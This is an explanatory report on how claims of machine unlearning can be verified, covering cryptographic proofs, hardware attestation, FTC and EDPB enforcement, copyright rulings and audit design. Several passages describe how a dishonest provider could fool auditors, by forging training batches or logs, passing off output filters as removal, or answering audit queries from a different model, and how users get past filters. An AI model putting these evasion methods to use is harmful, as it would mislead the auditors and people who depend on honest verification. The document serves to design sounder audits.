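Some verification schemes for unlearning are unreliable against a dishonest provider, as Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024. Cryptographic proofs aim at a guarantee that doesn't depend on the provider's honesty, though it covers only the computation itself. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, set out how such a guarantee could work. Applied to the choir newsletter, it has four steps:

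1. **Commitment.** The company publishes a short digital fingerprint, or hash, of its model, and others of its list of training records and its list of deleted records. Nobody can recover the contents from the fingerprints, and the company can't later change the contents without changing the fingerprints.
2. **Update.** The company runs an unlearning operator that both sides agreed on beforehand. It moves the newsletter from the training list to the deleted list and publishes new fingerprints.
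3. **Proof.** The company computes a proof that the new model is what the agreed operator produces from the old one, that nothing has left the deleted list, and that no record is on both lists.
4. **Check.** Hanna Brook, or an auditor acting for her, checks the proof against the old and new fingerprints. She also receives a short proof that the newsletter is on the deleted list, from which it follows that it is no longer on the training list.

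To build the proof, a program rewrites the computation as a long list of equations. For example, if a weight is 0.40, the step size is 0.1 and the gradient is 0.3, one equation is 0.40 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.37, where 0.37 is the new weight. The proof shows that the company knows values that satisfy all the equations and match the fingerprints. In a zero-knowledge proof, the checker learns nothing else about those values, so the company can keep its weights and data secret.

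The chain has to start with the original training. Otherwise the company could commit to a list that never included the newsletter, or to a model that wasn't trained on the listed data. The chain also has to continue after the deletion, because a later update could put the newsletter back. So in Eisenhofer and colleagues' design, every user checks every update, unless they all trust an auditor to do it for them.

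*zkUnlearner* replaces the changing training list with a fixed one and a hidden row of switches. Each record i has a switch bᵢ, set to 1 if the record counts and 0 if the company has deleted it, and the proof uses the gradient

g = Σ bᵢ · gᵢ / Σ bᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient from record i alone. If three pages have gradients of 5, 1 and 3, the average is 3, and switching off the first changes it to 2. The switches add only 0.17% to the number of equations for a small neural network. They also conceal which records the company deleted and how many, so the proof gives outsiders less of a clue about who asked. Similar switches can mask part of a record, which in principle would let the company drop the address from the newsletter and keep the concert dates. But the fixed list creates an awkward problem for privacy requests: the company seems to need the deleted newsletter in order to compute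 later proofs.

Proving that the arithmetic was right doesn't prevent the forged batches described earlier, because the provider still chooses each batch. *zkUnlearner* removes that choice with a verifiable random function, which produces numbers that anyone can check and the provider can't control. With 1,024 records and batches of ten, a provider that chooses freely can search about 3 × 10²³ possible batches at each step. The random function leaves it with 103 batches in a whole pass through the data. This makes a close match far less likely, although *zkUnlearner* doesn't establish how unlikely.

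Special hardware can replace much of the mathematics. *Proof of Unlearning* (2022), by Weng and colleagues, uses Intel's SGX, which sets aside an area of memory, called an enclave, that the rest of the computer can neither read nor alter. The processor signs a statement containing a fingerprint of the enclave's code and data, and a remote user can check the signature through Intel. The user has to trust Intel and the chip, but the provider doesn't have to turn every multiplication into an equation.

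### How large a model the proofs can handle

Training is much harder to prove than a single answer, because the proof must cover the model's predictions, the gradients and the change to the weights at every step. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, report that an earlier system called Kaizen needs about 15 minutes for each training step of VGG-11, an image classifier far smaller than current language models. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. They consider proving every step impractical for large language models with current techniques.

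The table shows the largest model for which four projects timed their proofs.

| Project | Largest model | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhofer and colleagues | Network with four hidden neurons | Training for three passes over 100 examples | 24 minutes | 7 minutes |
| *zkUnlearner* | Network with four hidden neurons | One training step on 50 examples | 0.9 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
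| ZK-APEX | Image classifier with about 86 million weights | One edit to the weights | 2 hours | 10 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | Language model with 13 billion weights | Main operations in one evaluation, with no unlearning | 131 seconds | Under half a second |

The big jump in the third row comes from choosing an operator that is easy to prove. Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025), in *ZK-APEX*, consider phones that adapt a company's model to their owners' private data. When the company wants to remove some of its original training data, it publishes a list of weights to set to zero, 4% of those in selected layers. Each phone zeroes them and then adjusts the other weights to protect what it learned from its owner. The best adjustment solves a set of linear equations, so the proof only has to confirm that the phone's answer satisfies them, without repeating the work of finding it.

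Maheri and colleagues estimated how long it would take to prove other operators on the same classifier by timing small pieces and scaling up. Their estimates were 4.9 million hours, or about 560 years, for one pass of gradient ascent and about 2,850 years for full retraining. Judged by its outputs, the low-compute edit did about as well as retraining. It reduced accuracy on the kind of pictures to be forgotten from 89.5% to 50.2%, compared with 50.1% for the retrained reference.

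In this system the phone proves something to the company, which is the reverse of Hanna Brook's case. A company that wanted to convince her would also have to prove that it had used her three pages to choose which weights to zero. Maheri and colleagues also tried the edit on a language model with 125 million weights. Its accuracy on the code to be forgotten dropped from 65.3% to 61.8%, close to the reference's 61.5%. However, they timed the proofs only on the image classifier.

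zkLLMPoT reaches a much larger size because, despite its name, it proves nothing about how the provider trained the model. The provider commits to the weights, the auditor then picks some text, and the provider proves how well the committed model predicts it. The order matters, because a provider that knew the text beforehand could tune the model to it. An auditor could use this to obtain a trustworthy loss for "Hanna Brook lives at 14 Mill Lane" without seeing the weights. Like the output tests, this would be evidence only about the wording the auditor chose. The times in the table also add up separately measured operations, so a complete audit could take longer. And the proof uses a copy of the model with rounded weights, which matters because rounding can restore content that unlearning had suppressed.

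None of the four projects timed a proof of unlearning on a large language model or an image generator. For such models, a provider may currently be able to prove that it made a simple edit or obtained a test result, but not that it retrained the model.

### What a valid proof leaves open

When everything works, the checker knows that the committed new model came from running the agreed procedure on the committed old model and the declared data. Maheri and colleagues state the limit: "Semantic forgetting is not a cryptographic guarantee." They measure forgetting separately, by experiment.

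The unlearning operators that are quickest to prove give the weakest assurance of removal. Eisenhofer and colleagues timed proofs for three operators on a linear regression model, deleting ten of 100 examples. The proof took almost five minutes for retraining, 2 minutes 18 seconds for subtracting the weight changes that the deleted examples had caused, and 53 seconds for gradient ascent. Retraining has the strongest claim to removal, while gradient ascent often only suppresses content in language models. A company could therefore give Hanna Brook a valid proof that it ran gradient ascent on her pages while the address remained in the weights.

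Undeclared copies are a separate problem. Eisenhofer and colleagues give every record its own identifier, so the original membership list and the web page that copied it count as two records. If the company deletes only the first, its proof is valid but the address stays in the training data. A dishonest provider could also add a deleted page again under an invented user's name. A public log of all additions might expose this, but as they point out, an honest person may have submitted the same text. *zkUnlearner* proposes a further proof that flags any record whose gradient is very close to the deleted one's. This would probably catch the web copy, but it doesn't settle whether to delete it, because the copy may belong to someone who wants the model to keep it.

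A proof about the new model also cannot show that the old one has been erased. Maheri and colleagues leave secure erasure outside their system and require only that every later prediction come from the committed model, a requirement that someone still has to enforce.

### Tying the proof to the model that answers

To show which model serves users, the provider could load the unlearned model into a protected area of trusted hardware, and the chip would sign a fingerprint of the weights and the program running them. Hanna Brook's auditor would compare this with the fingerprint in the unlearning proof. If the two match, and the chip also signs each answer, the provider can't pass the audit with one model and answer users with another.

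A provider could instead prove cryptographically that a committed language model produced each answer. Liang and colleagues mention two systems that produce such proofs, zkLLM and zkGPT. If each proof took a minute or two, proving every answer would be far too slow for a chatbot. But an auditor could spot-check answers, as long as the provider had recorded them before learning which ones the auditor would choose. If the provider had used the old model for one answer in a hundred, it could not prove those answers, and a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time.

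The individual components are more mature than the complete system. By 2022, companies could buy attested enclaves, but these ran on ordinary processors, and large models need graphics cards. Newer data-centre graphics cards have their own protected modes. The hardware also needs protection against rollback, in which the machine's owner restores an older saved state. In an unlearning system, that state could be the model from before the deletion, and *Proof of Unlearning* includes measures to prevent such a rollback.

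Research on verifying unlearning has mostly left the question of which model answers users to other work. Eisenhofer and colleagues treat it as a separate problem, and *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) still places attestation outside its method. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) includes proof of unlearning as one step in a verifiable chain, but a provider would also need working proofs for the other steps.

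The signed fingerprint also has to cover more than the weights, because a retrieval store that still holds the newsletter can undo the removal.

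## Case reports from products, regulators and courts

Regulators began ordering companies to remove data from AI systems before most of these proofs existed. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had a photo company destroy its face recognition models, and the only evidence it required was a sworn statement. In each public case, it matters whether the company had to remove the content or only suppress it, and whether anyone outside the company checked.

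### What companies do with a deletion request

Hanna Brook's request would probably lead to a filter. In July 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum, a US non-profit, brought academic researchers together with data protection regulators. Gray and Smith (2025), in *Technologist Roundtable*, report that the researchers agreed that developers did not yet routinely retrain models or edit weights to remove content, and that most used filters to keep unwanted material out of answers. The four researchers know the field well; one co-wrote *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* and another helped to build the TOFU benchmark. But they gave an informed opinion, not the results of a survey of companies, and it is now more than a year old. A developer could also have edited a deployed model without announcing it.

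The researchers said developers prefer filters partly because information in the weights is tangled together, so removing knowledge about biological weapons can make a model worse at science in general and even at writing essays. Finding the data is also difficult, because a search for an address, for example, has to catch all the ways people write it. A developer could train a program to find every passage from the first Harry Potter book in a training set, but doing the same for every copyrighted book may not be feasible. One researcher objected to relying on filters because users can get around them, and argued that what a model stores matters regardless of what it normally outputs.

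A company can also honour part of an erasure request without changing the model. In *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, Kota describes how privacy teams delete the source data everywhere they store it and exclude it from later training, but leave existing models unchanged. Kota is a senior product manager at Microsoft but writes about privacy teams in general. Kota acknowledges that no enforcement case has tested this approach.

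Kota defends the practice if the training was lawful, the request comes from one person, and evaluation shows that the model neither memorises nor leaks the data. In that case, retraining would do little for the person's privacy, because the influence of her data is diluted across billions of weights. If any condition fails, Kota would reconsider retraining at a planned update. Hanna Brook's request fails the last condition because the chatbot gives her address to anyone who asks. In less obvious cases, the decision depends on the company's own evaluation.

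According to Kota, companies can already guarantee and audit exclusion from future training. That is plausible for a customer's account, which has an identifier, but much less certain for scraped text. The company might delete the choir newsletter and then collect it again from a site that has copied it. To prevent this, it would have to keep a record of what to exclude, as it would for a filter.

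Excluding data from future training also does little unless the company eventually trains a new model from scratch. One roundtable participant thought that developers might do this less often as their model families mature, and update an existing base model instead. Suppose the company updates its chatbot every three months by training the previous version further, without the three pages. It would keep its promise to exclude the pages from future training, but their influence could persist from one version to the next. Less frequent retraining from scratch would also make it impractical to save up deletion requests for the next full retraining.

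Some participants suggested designing models from the start so that data can be removed. A developer could first train a base model on safe material, then add the data most likely to attract deletion requests in a later stage. To remove something, the developer would repeat only the later stage. Developers would have to predict which data people will object to, and few would have predicted, for example, an objection to a choir newsletter.

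### Blocks that users noticed

The public often learns of a filter when it blocks too much. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name David Mayer. The answer broke off at the name and an error message appeared. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and lifted the block. Users found several other names that had the same effect, including those of two men about whom ChatGPT had earlier made false claims. It had said that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, and that Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, had been accused of sexual harassment.

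The way the answers broke off suggests a filter on the output, since a model that had lost the name would have written something else. A filter may be a reasonable remedy for an invented accusation, because there may be no training document to remove. It would suit Hanna Brook less well. A filter on her name would stop the chatbot from answering "Who lives at 14 Mill Lane?" but not necessarily "Where does Hanna Brook live?", because the answer to that can be the address alone. It would also block harmless answers about everyone else called Hanna Brook, and anyone who typed the name would learn from the error message that something was being withheld.

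In January 2026, after users of the social network X had used the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, the company restricted the editing of pictures of real people. Reporters who tested the tool afterwards could still obtain sexualised pictures in some cases. Their tests showed that suppression was incomplete, but could not show how often the restrictions worked in ordinary use. An EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery applies from 2 December 2026. The ban concerns what a tool produces, so providers may be able to comply by suppressing such images if their controls withstand users' attempts to get around them.

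Such reports are a poor guide to how well filters work overall, because users notice a broken answer or a prohibited picture, but nobody reports an address that a chatbot withheld without saying so.

### Destroying the whole model

The FTC has taken a more drastic approach to data that companies obtained improperly. It alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they opted in, but then turned it on automatically for everyone outside three US states and the European Union. The company also promised to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts, but the FTC alleged that it deleted none until at least October 2019. Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

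Earlier settlements let companies keep what they built from such data. The JOLT Digest, published by a Harvard law journal, contrasts Everalbum's settlement with a $170 million fine for Google over children's data and a $5 billion fine for Facebook over its privacy controls. Both companies kept their algorithms. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the new requirement an "important course correction".

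In March 2022, a court approved a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, the FTC announced. Lina Khan, then FTC chair, accused them of marketing weight management services to children as young as eight and illegally collecting their health information, according to the Justice Department's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc*. The table compares the settlement's terms with Everalbum's, which come from the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*. The WW terms come from two law firms' accounts, Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) and Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022).

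| | Everalbum | WW and Kurbo |
|---|---|---|
| Models to destroy | Any developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users | Any developed "in whole or in part" with children's personal information from the Kurbo programme |
| Other data to delete | Photos and videos from deactivated accounts; face data from users who had not consented | Information from accounts without notice to parents and their consent |
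| Deadline for the models | 90 days | 90 days |
| Proof that the models are gone | Statement sworn under penalty of perjury | Statement sworn under penalty of perjury |
| Further duties | Consent before using biometric information to train face recognition models | $1.5 million penalty; deletion of children's data within a year of a customer's last use of the app |

Both orders require removal in the strictest sense. The phrase "in whole or in part" sets no minimum, so one photograph among millions would be enough to require a model's deletion. Nobody has to find the photograph's influence in the weights, because all the weights must be deleted, along with everything else the model learned.

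The harder task is identifying every model the order covers. The company needs records of which data went into which model, and it has to find all the copies. Everalbum's order also doesn't mention distillation, and a company could use a model to train a successor before destroying the original. The phrase "in part" might cover the successor, but the order doesn't make this clear.

Besides requiring the sworn statement, the FTC can demand further reports and records on ten days' notice, interview staff who agree to talk, and have its own people pose as customers. Everalbum also had to report on its compliance after a year, and the order lasts for at least 20 years. But the order doesn't require an outside expert to inspect the company's servers. Posing as a customer can reveal what a product does, but not whether an engineer still has a copy of the old weights. In a letter about the settlement,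 the FTC described the sworn statements as "confirming deletion". The threat of a perjury charge gives the signer a good reason to be honest, but they can confirm only the deletion of copies they know about.

Everalbum could also keep material that another law or a court required it to preserve, such as evidence in pending litigation. It had to describe what it kept and why, then confirm the deletion within 30 days after the obligation ended. Such an exception could delay removal for years at an AI company facing several lawsuits, because the model itself may be evidence.

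Both orders predate ChatGPT, and few regulators would destroy a chatbot with millions of users over three pages about one person. Hutson, Whitney and Conrad argue in *Forget Me Not?* that the severity of a remedy should match the harm, with targeted unlearning at one end and destruction of the model at the other. They recommend exact or certified unlearning for legally significant requests, because it would leave a record for auditors, and lighter filters for everyday safety. This division is sensible in principle, but a regulator that asked for targeted unlearning of a large language model today would often have to accept a method without proof that it works. Hutson and colleagues also warn that an incomplete technical fix could take the place of real accountability.

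### What European regulators mean by erasure

If Hanna Brook lived in the EU, she could rely on Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. It is less clear what a company must do to a trained model. Kolpakov, in *The AI right to unlearn*, observes that there is still no consensus on what counts as successful erasure from a probabilistic system.

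The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) coordinates the national data protection authorities. Its *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (2025) treats erasure as reversing a model's memorisation of personal data, which means deleting both the data used for training and its influence on the model. The practice that Kota describes meets only one of these requirements, and a filter meets neither.

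The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted at the request of the Irish authority, gives companies more leeway. The GDPR doesn't apply to running a model if doing so involves no personal data, so much depends on whether the model counts as anonymous. To qualify, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, as must the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment has to consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

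A filter might satisfy the condition about queries but probably not the one about extraction, because the company can switch the filter off and examine the model. Removing the address of one person who complained would also not make the model anonymous, because it has to be safe for everyone whose data went into it.

National authorities decide these claims case by case, starting from the company's own documentation. The EDPB suggests evidence they may consider, such as steps to limit personal data in training and resistance to state-of-the-art attacks, but does not require a particular test. Two authorities could therefore ask for different evidence from companies making the same claim.

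The EDPB also mentions unlearning as a possible safeguard. A company that relies on its legitimate interests to justify training must weigh them against the interests and rights of the people in the data, and extra safeguards can help its case. The company might invite people to report that a model has repeated their data and explain how to reproduce the answer, so that it can try to unlearn the data. After release, it might use output filters or further training that attempts to "remove or suppress personal data". The EDPB presents removal and suppression as alternatives here, but as examples of measures that go beyond a company's legal duties, so the passage doesn't establish that suppression satisfies a request under Article 17.

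If the original training was unlawful, authorities can go further and order the company to erase part of the dataset or, where that is not possible, the whole dataset, the model or both. They should consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the infringement, the volume of data and whether the remedy is technically and financially feasible. They may also consider whether the company could fix the problem by retraining. Destroying a model is therefore a last resort under this scheme, whereas the FTC's orders required it for every affected model.

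Removal also has to reach other companies that run the same model. The EDPB says that authorities should consider whether those companies checked where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court had found an infringement. The original developer may also have to notify those companies of an erasure. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must declare that they comply with data protection law, but the EDPB warns that a self-declaration may not be conclusive.

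In July 2026 the EDPB returned to the subject in draft guidance on scraping, the automated collection of web pages. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) is open for comment until 30 October 2026. The EDPB states that, with current technology, companies cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. It lists this among the consequences for the people concerned, and a greater impact on them makes it harder for a company to rely on its legitimate interests. A company that points out that unlearning is difficult may therefore weaken its own justification for collecting the data.

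The draft puts more weight on prevention. Before scraping, companies should set precise criteria and exclude sites that clearly object. During collection, they should use filters that recognise personal data by its format, such as telephone numbers. These filters would be less reliable at detecting a description such as "Hanna, who lives in the last house on Mill Lane". A company that doesn't need to identify the people in its data need not collect extra information just to handle their requests. To have her address erased, Hanna Brook might first have to give the company enough information to find her in the data, such as her name and links to the pages.

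The draft also says that a model expected to produce personal data should comply with the principle of accuracy. This would count against a filter like GapVeil, which may avoid disclosing a true address by inventing a false one.

Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the draft for openly stating the limits of unlearning, but argues that its requirements do not always reflect them. This criticism has some merit, because companies can follow the advice on prevention when they collect data in future, but it offers little help with a model that already contains someone's address.

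The AI Act gives providers further reasons to remove content, though what they must prove depends on their aim. Marino and colleagues point out that a provider using unlearning to make a high-risk system more accurate, for example by removing mislabelled medical records, needs to show only that accuracy has improved, not that nothing remains of the records. They think providers must meet the Act's separate rules on training data quality in the dataset itself, so changing the model later can't fix a violation. They consider it an open question whether a provider that repairs its dataset must also remove the bad data's influence from models already trained on it.

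### Two judgments on whether a model contains a work

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London decided whether a trained model can itself be a copy of the works used to train it. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court considered the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos durch die Nacht". GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, showed that simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics. OpenAI argued that its models do not store specific training data and only reflect what they have learned from the whole training set.

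The court compared the answers with the original lyrics and ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex. It concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that this counted as reproduction under copyright law even though the text existed only as numbers in the weights. The exception for text and data mining did not apply, because it covers copying for analysis and not the lasting storage of a work in a model. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the answers, rather than the users who typed the prompts. The judgment was not final when issued.

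A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, accused Stability of using its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that this had taken place in the UK. It also dropped its claim about the generator's pictures, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts in question, and this suppression gave Getty what it could have won on that claim.

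The remaining copyright question was whether Stability had brought an infringing copy into the UK by making the model available there. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not, because it did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures, even though training on them had changed its weights. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

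The judgments conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Munich court had evidence that the models could reproduce particular lyrics. In London, Getty argued that a model should count as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have involved infringement, not that the weights stored its photographs. The judge therefore did not have to decide what would follow if someone extracted a nearly identical photograph from the model. The courts also applied different legal rules. The songs and photographs in these cases are poor evidence of how much other models memorise.

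The Munich court was concerned with whether a model still contains a work it was trained on, while the London court refused to treat the mere influence of training data as a copy. If other courts follow the Munich reasoning, a provider that adds a filter may prevent infringing answers but still hold an unlawful copy in the weights, and would have to remove the memorised lyrics themselves. Under the London reasoning, a provider that has removed memorised works need not also erase every effect of training on them, at least for this kind of claim.

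The evidence was much simpler than the tests researchers use. In Munich, GEMA supplied prompts and answers, and the court compared the texts. This was suitable for showing that a model could reproduce lyrics, and it fits the 2025 roundtable's advice that a test should match the purpose of removal. According to Gray and Smith, the participants thought a provider trying to prevent exact copying should test for exact copying, whereas one trying to protect someone's privacy should test whether the facts still appear in any wording.

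If OpenAI added an effective filter, GEMA's prompts would no longer produce the lyrics, and the same evidence would be much harder to obtain. To pursue the claim that the model contains a copy, GEMA would need the court to order either access to the model without its filters or an expert test of whether the lyrics can be recovered from it.

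## What an audit of a removal claim would need

If GEMA obtained such an order, the expert would still have to decide what to test for, which copy of the model to test, and which result would count as a failure. Researchers have not agreed on a procedure, and Feng and colleagues list auditability among the field's open problems. But most parts of a procedure exist, and they can be combined into one for the company that holds Hanna Brook's address.

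### A claim that could turn out to be false

"We have removed your address" is too vague to audit. Feng and colleagues ask for a record that defines the target and describes how the testers built their queries, what the operator assumes, what access they had, which auxiliary models the system uses and what each stage costs. The company could write something like this:

- Target: any answer that links Hanna Brook with 14 Mill Lane, including a description that identifies the house.
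- Operator: NPO with a retain term, applied to the chatbot's weights. The company also deleted the three pages from its training data and its retrieval store.
- Other layers: no filter on prompts or answers concerns her.
- Queries covered: direct, reworded and reversed questions in English and Welsh, with or without a photograph of the house.
- Claim: the system discloses the address in fewer than one answer in 1,000, and the weights no longer hold it.

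Each line rules out an excuse. Feng and colleagues warn that a fall in successful attacks may reflect a narrow set of attacks, a hidden filter or unreported extra computation. A company that tested only direct English questions would have to say so in the fourth line, and one that blocks the words "Mill Lane" would contradict the third.

An auditor would need to know how much computing time a removal method uses, because this can show where the suppression takes place. Suppose the company reports that unlearning took four minutes, but a second model now checks every answer. If each check takes half a second of computing and the chatbot gives ten million answers a day, the checks use about 58 days of computer time every day. The company would be tempted to switch them off, and the chatbot might then give out the address again.

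### Something to compare the model with

The natural comparison is with a model retrained without the three pages, but nobody will retrain a commercial chatbot for one request. The auditor can start by testing the original model instead. If the original never output the address, the new model's failure to output it is no evidence that unlearning worked.

The auditor also needs examples of content that the company meant to keep, to use as controls. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, the method that compares internal states was right in 99.1% of cases when a whole class was meant to be removed, and in 95.7% when selected pictures were. Without controls, these figures fell to 84.2% and 77.4%, because the auditor could no longer tell a targeted change from general drift. With controls, the method also usually detected when a provider had unlearned the wrong pictures.

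The auditor also needs to know how the model behaves when it hasn't been trained on someone's address, which retained content can't show. The auditor could test this with people whose addresses were first printed after the company had collected its training data. If the model is trained a little further on other choirs' newsletters and then gives Hanna Brook's address 30% of the time but these people's addresses only 2% of the time, it probably still holds hers. The comparison is fair only if the retain set offers similar clues about everyone. Otherwise the model could infer Brook's address from a street directory, and the auditor would mistake that for a trace of the three pages.

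### Access matched to the claim

The company's claim combines suppression with removal from the weights, and auditing each requires different access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds two categories to the usual black-, grey- and white-box access. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how a company built and deployed the system, such as code, training data and internal test results. "De facto white-box" access lets an auditor run any process on the model remotely without being able to copy its weights.

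| Claim | What the auditor has to do | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Question the system that users reach, in all the declared ways | Black-box |
| Access control | Attack the system, examine each filter separately, and find out where else the company runs the model | Black-box, plus the filters and deployment records |
| Removal of the target from the weights | Run the model without filters, train it further, round its weights and read its activations | White-box or de facto white-box, plus the original model |
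| Removal of the forget set's influence | Do all of this, find every copy of the pages, and check or repeat the unlearning procedure | As above, plus training data, code and records |

A black-box audit can still require a lot from the auditor. The one designed by Sarmasarkar and colleagues does not inspect the unlearned model's internals, but the auditor needs the repeated training runs, the initial weights and the order of the training examples. An outsider who can only use a chat interface has none of these.

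### The dispute over access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits are too weak, for several reasons that apply directly to unlearning. An auditor with only black-box access can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. Testing a finite number of queries can't guarantee how the system will answer others. A developer that knows the test questions can change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

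*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, since it provides concrete evidence about the particular system and works for any kind of model. It warns that overly broad access could damage a company's competitive position or help someone exploit weaknesses in the system. That minimum is compatible with much of what Casper and colleagues say, because a minimum for all audits needn't be enough for a removal claim. The conflict is over how far to trust black-box results, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats as guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice.

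An attack in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* shows that those results may reveal little about the model. The provider keeps a list of the pictures it was asked to forget. When someone submits one of them, the system returns the answer for a similar picture that was never in the training data. It answers everything else with the unchanged model. For requests to remove whole classes, a second version of the attack retrains only the classifier's last layer. Three checks based on outputs accepted about 97% of these fakes, while the comparison of internal states rejected more than 99%.

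These were image classifiers, and the first version recognises only exact copies. A chatbot's provider would need something that recognises reworded questions about Hanna Brook, which is roughly what an ordinary output filter does. Using the filter would be legitimate if the provider claimed only to suppress the information, but fraudulent if it claimed to have removed it, even though the chatbot's answers would be identical.

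Hiding the test questions helps only partly. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) uses cryptography to conceal the auditor's queries, so that a provider can't give auditors special answers that customers don't get. A filter applied to all users would still pass, since it doesn't depend on recognising the auditor.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists leaks of intellectual property, weaker security and demands on staff among the reasons providers have to resist deeper access. An evaluator who works for several developers might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The paper suggests that the benefits may still outweigh these problems, because companies often volunteer for assessments that no law requires. That is weak evidence for white-box audits, since a company that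 volunteers can also choose how much to reveal.

Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. An auditor could develop tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one, which never leaves the company's servers. Auditors could also work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules would add legal protection, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may pose a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors do, because rival developers regularly try to recruit a company's staff.

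Remote access needs careful design because certain combinations of weights and activations could allow someone to reconstruct the model, although a small subset of the weights would probably reveal little. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling a developer's objections to particular requests.

Fear of leaks is a weak reason to refuse Hanna Brook's audit, because the auditor needs to know only how often the address appears after a little training or rounding, and would learn almost nothing about the rest of the model from those figures. The company could run the auditor's program itself and return the counts, but the auditor would then have to trust that it ran the program on the right model. The audit therefore depends more on attestation when a company guards its weights more closely.

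### Tests fixed in advance

The auditor should write down the tests and the results that would count as failure before seeing any answers. An auditor whom the company pays then can't quietly drop an awkward test, and a hostile one can't keep adding tests until the model fails. A third party can hold the exact questions so that the company doesn't see them. A plan for Hanna Brook might look like this, with illustrative thresholds:

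| Test | Procedure | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Ask 30,000 independent questions in the declared forms and languages | 22 or more disclosures |
| Further training | Train a copy on other choirs' newsletters, then ask again | The address appears significantly more often than the unseen addresses |
| Rounding | Reduce the weights to four bits, then ask again | 22 or more disclosures in 30,000 answers |
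| Boundary content | Ask 500 questions about Mill Lane, the choir and other people called Brook, all of which the original model answered correctly | More than 25 wrong answers |
| Retrieval store | Search for the three pages and for copies of them | Any page found |

The audit uses a threshold of 22 disclosures because the company claimed a low rate of disclosure rather than none. Suppose the true rate is 0.05%, half the declared limit of 0.1%. An auditor who asked 3,000 questions and failed the company for a single disclosure would fail it 78% of the time, even though the company's claim is true. With 30,000 questions and a threshold of 22, the company would fail about 5% of the time. If the true rate were 0.1%, the company would pass about 5% of the time.

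In the boundary test, statistics can establish whether the model has lost 5% of its answers about the choir, but someone has to judge whether removing the address justifies that loss.

An audit can also pass a request that was only partly completed. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* tested this by having the provider carry out only part of each request. When the provider had removed three quarters of the data, the claim still passed the audit in 84% of cases for requests to remove whole classes and 65% for requests to remove selected pictures. The auditor should therefore publish the measurements along with the verdict, and check separately that the company dealt with all three of Hanna Brook's pages.

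### How several tests can fail an honest provider

As with the planted markers, an audit that requires a company to pass every test will often fail an honest one. With ten independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, an honest company passes all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the audit wrongly fails it about 40% of the time.

The simplest remedy is to allow each test a false alarm rate of only 0.5%, which lowers the rate for the whole audit to 4.9%. But stricter tests miss more failed removals. If a test's scores follow a bell curve and it catches a failed removal 60% of the time at the 5% level, it catches only about 25% at the 0.5% level. If all ten tests would react to the same fault, together they would still catch it 94% of the time. But if the address survives only in Welsh and just one test uses Welsh, the chance of finding it drops from 60% to about 25%.

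The auditor could instead fail the company only when at least two tests fail. This lowers the false alarm rate to 8.6%, but the audit would then usually miss an address that survives only in Welsh. A better plan is to run fewer tests, each aimed at a likely failure and large enough to be reliable at the stricter level.

Tests of one model are rarely independent. If the same quirk makes the model fail several tests at once, the false alarm rate is between 5% and 40%. The auditor can estimate it by running all the tests on models that were never trained on the content.

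### The served model and its updates

The company also has to show that the audited model is the one that answers users, which requires attestation. Its own training logs aren't enough because, as *Towards Reliable Forgetting* notes, a provider that controls the logs can forge them. If the training program sent a fingerprint of each log to an outside party as it wrote the log, the provider at least couldn't change the log unnoticed later, though a false entry could still be written at the start.

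An audit covers one version of the system. Further training, compression, a new retrieval store or the removal of another person's data could each bring the address back. The company could repeat the output and boundary tests for every release, and the recovery tests whenever the weights change.

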